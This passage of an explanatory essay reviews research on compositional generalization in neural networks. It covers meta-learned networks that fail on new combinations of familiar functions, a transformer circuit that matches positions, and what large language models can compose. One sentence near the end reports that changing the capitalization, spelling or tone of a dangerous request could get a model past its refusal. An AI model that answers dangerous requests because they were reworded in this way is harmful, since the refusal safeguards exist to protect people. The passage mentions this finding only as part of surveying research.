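Some of the same researchers then retrained the network and tested it more thoroughly. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) report 95.2% correct on the original 200 languages. Making the network wider initially raised its score from 22% to 93%, but doubling the width again added only about two percentage points. Making it deeper did not reliably help.

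More examples did not always help. One network, trained with 15 examples per language, was right 88% of the time when given 25 examples during testing. With 40, it was right only 41% of the time, although the additional examples could only make the language clearer.

In another test, the examples implied that "dax" means blue followed by yellow, although no colour word in training had meant a sequence of two colours. The network reproduced all the examples correctly but produced only one colour when given "dax" alone, and no single set of word meanings is consistent with both results.

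Willkomm and colleagues also tested the network on a familiar arrangement of words and a familiar output pattern that had never appeared together in training, and it scored 95%. So it can recombine parts of rules, but it does much worse when one of the parts is new, even with just as many examples.

### Right on both parts, wrong on the whole

The most serious failure occurs when only the combination is new. Willkomm and colleagues used two functions the network had practised, one that reverses the order of its two parts and one that keeps it. The examples showed both functions, alone and together, and the questions were no longer than those in training.

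| Question | Correct |
|---|---|
| reverse, reverse, reverse | 100% |
| the inner part of reverse, keep, reverse, and then its last step, as two questions | both right in 98.8% of cases |
| reverse, keep, reverse, as one question | 0% |

For the second row, the researchers first asked the network to work out the inner part of the expression. Then they wrote the correct result into a new question, so the network only had to apply the last function. The network could do each step separately, but when it had to do both at once, it never gave the right answer, and in about 80% of cases it answered as if all three functions were "reverse".

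One of Lake and Baroni's released models failed in the same way. The lengths, rules and examples were all of a familiar kind, so their condition that a problem must resemble the training problems does not explain the failure. Willkomm and colleagues add that more practice on such chains might fix this failure, but would teach the network only one more structure, not how to work out the next one. They did not test this prediction, but they cite related evidence from a version of the method that uses pictures, where accuracy on three-step problems fell from 87% to 21% when the researchers removed two-step combinations from the training examples.

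Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not share the network's failures, but neither group tested people on these questions. Lake and Baroni's claim was about human-like systematicity, so the comparison with people is incomplete until someone runs that test.

### Matching positions instead of colours

A network of this kind can succeed by a method that doesn't depend on particular words or colours. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) trained a small transformer on a similar task. It answered 98% of test items correctly, though no test item had the same set of colours and functions as any training item. They then traced how it produced its answers.

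Suppose the question is "B S A", and the examples are A = red, B = blue, D = pink, and "A S D" = pink red. S swaps the two colours, so the answer is red blue. The network finds it in these steps:

1. A and B in the examples pick up their positions in the question. A is third and B is first.
2. The colours pick up these positions from their letters, so red is now marked "third" and blue "first".
3. In the example "A S D" = pink red, each colour of the answer picks up the position of its letter in that example. Pink is marked "third", because D is third, and red is marked "first".
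4. To write its first colour, the network looks at the first colour of the example's answer, which is pink, and takes the mark "third".
5. It looks for the colour that is third in the question, which is red, and writes it.

The network repeats the last two steps for the second colour. The second colour in the example's answer is marked "first", so the network writes blue. The positions act as roles and the colours as fillers, and attention does the matching.

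Tang and colleagues tested this by swapping the information about the positions of A and B. The part of the network that selects the answer then attended to blue instead of red, as predicted. They did not show that the network's whole answer changed, because they altered only one route and several attention heads have similar functions.

The method works for any colours and any function that rearranges them, as long as there is an example to follow. But it copies the pattern of one example and has no step in which the result of one function becomes the input of another, which the chain of reverse, keep and reverse requires. Willkomm and colleagues studied a different network, so this may not explain its failure, but a network that relied on such a method would fail in much the same way.

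### Would a perfect score have been enough?

Even a perfect score would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, because it would show systematic behaviour without explaining it. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this point with their list of four sentences.

They also object to training the network on people's answers. A network that learns to make human mistakes may imitate people well, but the challenge was about the properties of the system that produces the behaviour.

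*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) presents Lake's side of the argument. It attributes the improvement to "the right incentives and practice" and argues that we should hold networks to the same standard as people, who are not perfectly systematic either. People take shortcuts when learning invented languages, and they judge an argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. A network that shares these lapses may therefore describe human thinking better than a symbol system that makes no mistakes.

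This is a reasonable reply to anyone who demands perfection. It is a weaker reply to the result for the two functions, since a person with a pencil who could do both steps would surely combine them correctly. Meta-learning does offer the beginning of an explanation, because it is a kind of training that pushes an ordinary network towards systematic behaviour, and Chalmers had asked for something like this in 1993. But the training would have to work reliably to explain why there are no minds with gaps, and these networks have many gaps.

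### What large language models can compose

None of these experiments shows a limit of today's large language models, because the networks were tiny by comparison and each learned a single artificial task. Griffiths and colleagues agree with the critics that new architectures alone did not solve the problem and that training a network on perfectly systematic data doesn't make it systematic. But they consider the evidence from large language models much more favourable.

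A SCAN test depends on keeping combinations such as "jump twice" out of training. This makes language models difficult to test, because their training text contains that phrase many times. The text runs to trillions of words, so researchers can seldom be sure that a combination is new.

One way to test whether a model can form new combinations is to ask for ones that are very unlikely to exist already. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of a proof that there are infinitely many primes, written as a Shakespearean poem. Another way is to compare a model's output with its training data. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data. Models also write computer programs, which are symbolic structures with strict rules of composition.

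A third approach uses invented words. In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave their own task to GPT-4, which got 58% right, as Goodale and Mascarenhas point out. Models have improved so much since then that the figure is of historical interest.

Some weaknesses remained in 2025. Griffiths and colleagues report that changing the capitalization, spelling or tone of a dangerous request could lead a model to answer it when it would otherwise refuse. Models also did worse when the right answer was statistically unusual. They conclude that the gap between networks and people remains but is "smaller than ever".

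Willkomm and colleagues are more pessimistic, suggesting that large models may have the same problem as their small ones, hidden by the size and variety of the training data. Their experiments can't establish this, and one of them suggests otherwise. The small network could do each step of "reverse, keep, reverse" when someone wrote down the result of the first step for it. Current language models can write down and read intermediate results themselves. Woydt and colleagues had criticised Lake and Baroni's network for having to answer in one pass, without checking a rule against the examples, and they named the training of reasoning models as an important advance. A model that works in steps can turn a new combination into a series of familiar ones, so it may get the right answer even if its hidden layers could not compose the steps in a single pass.
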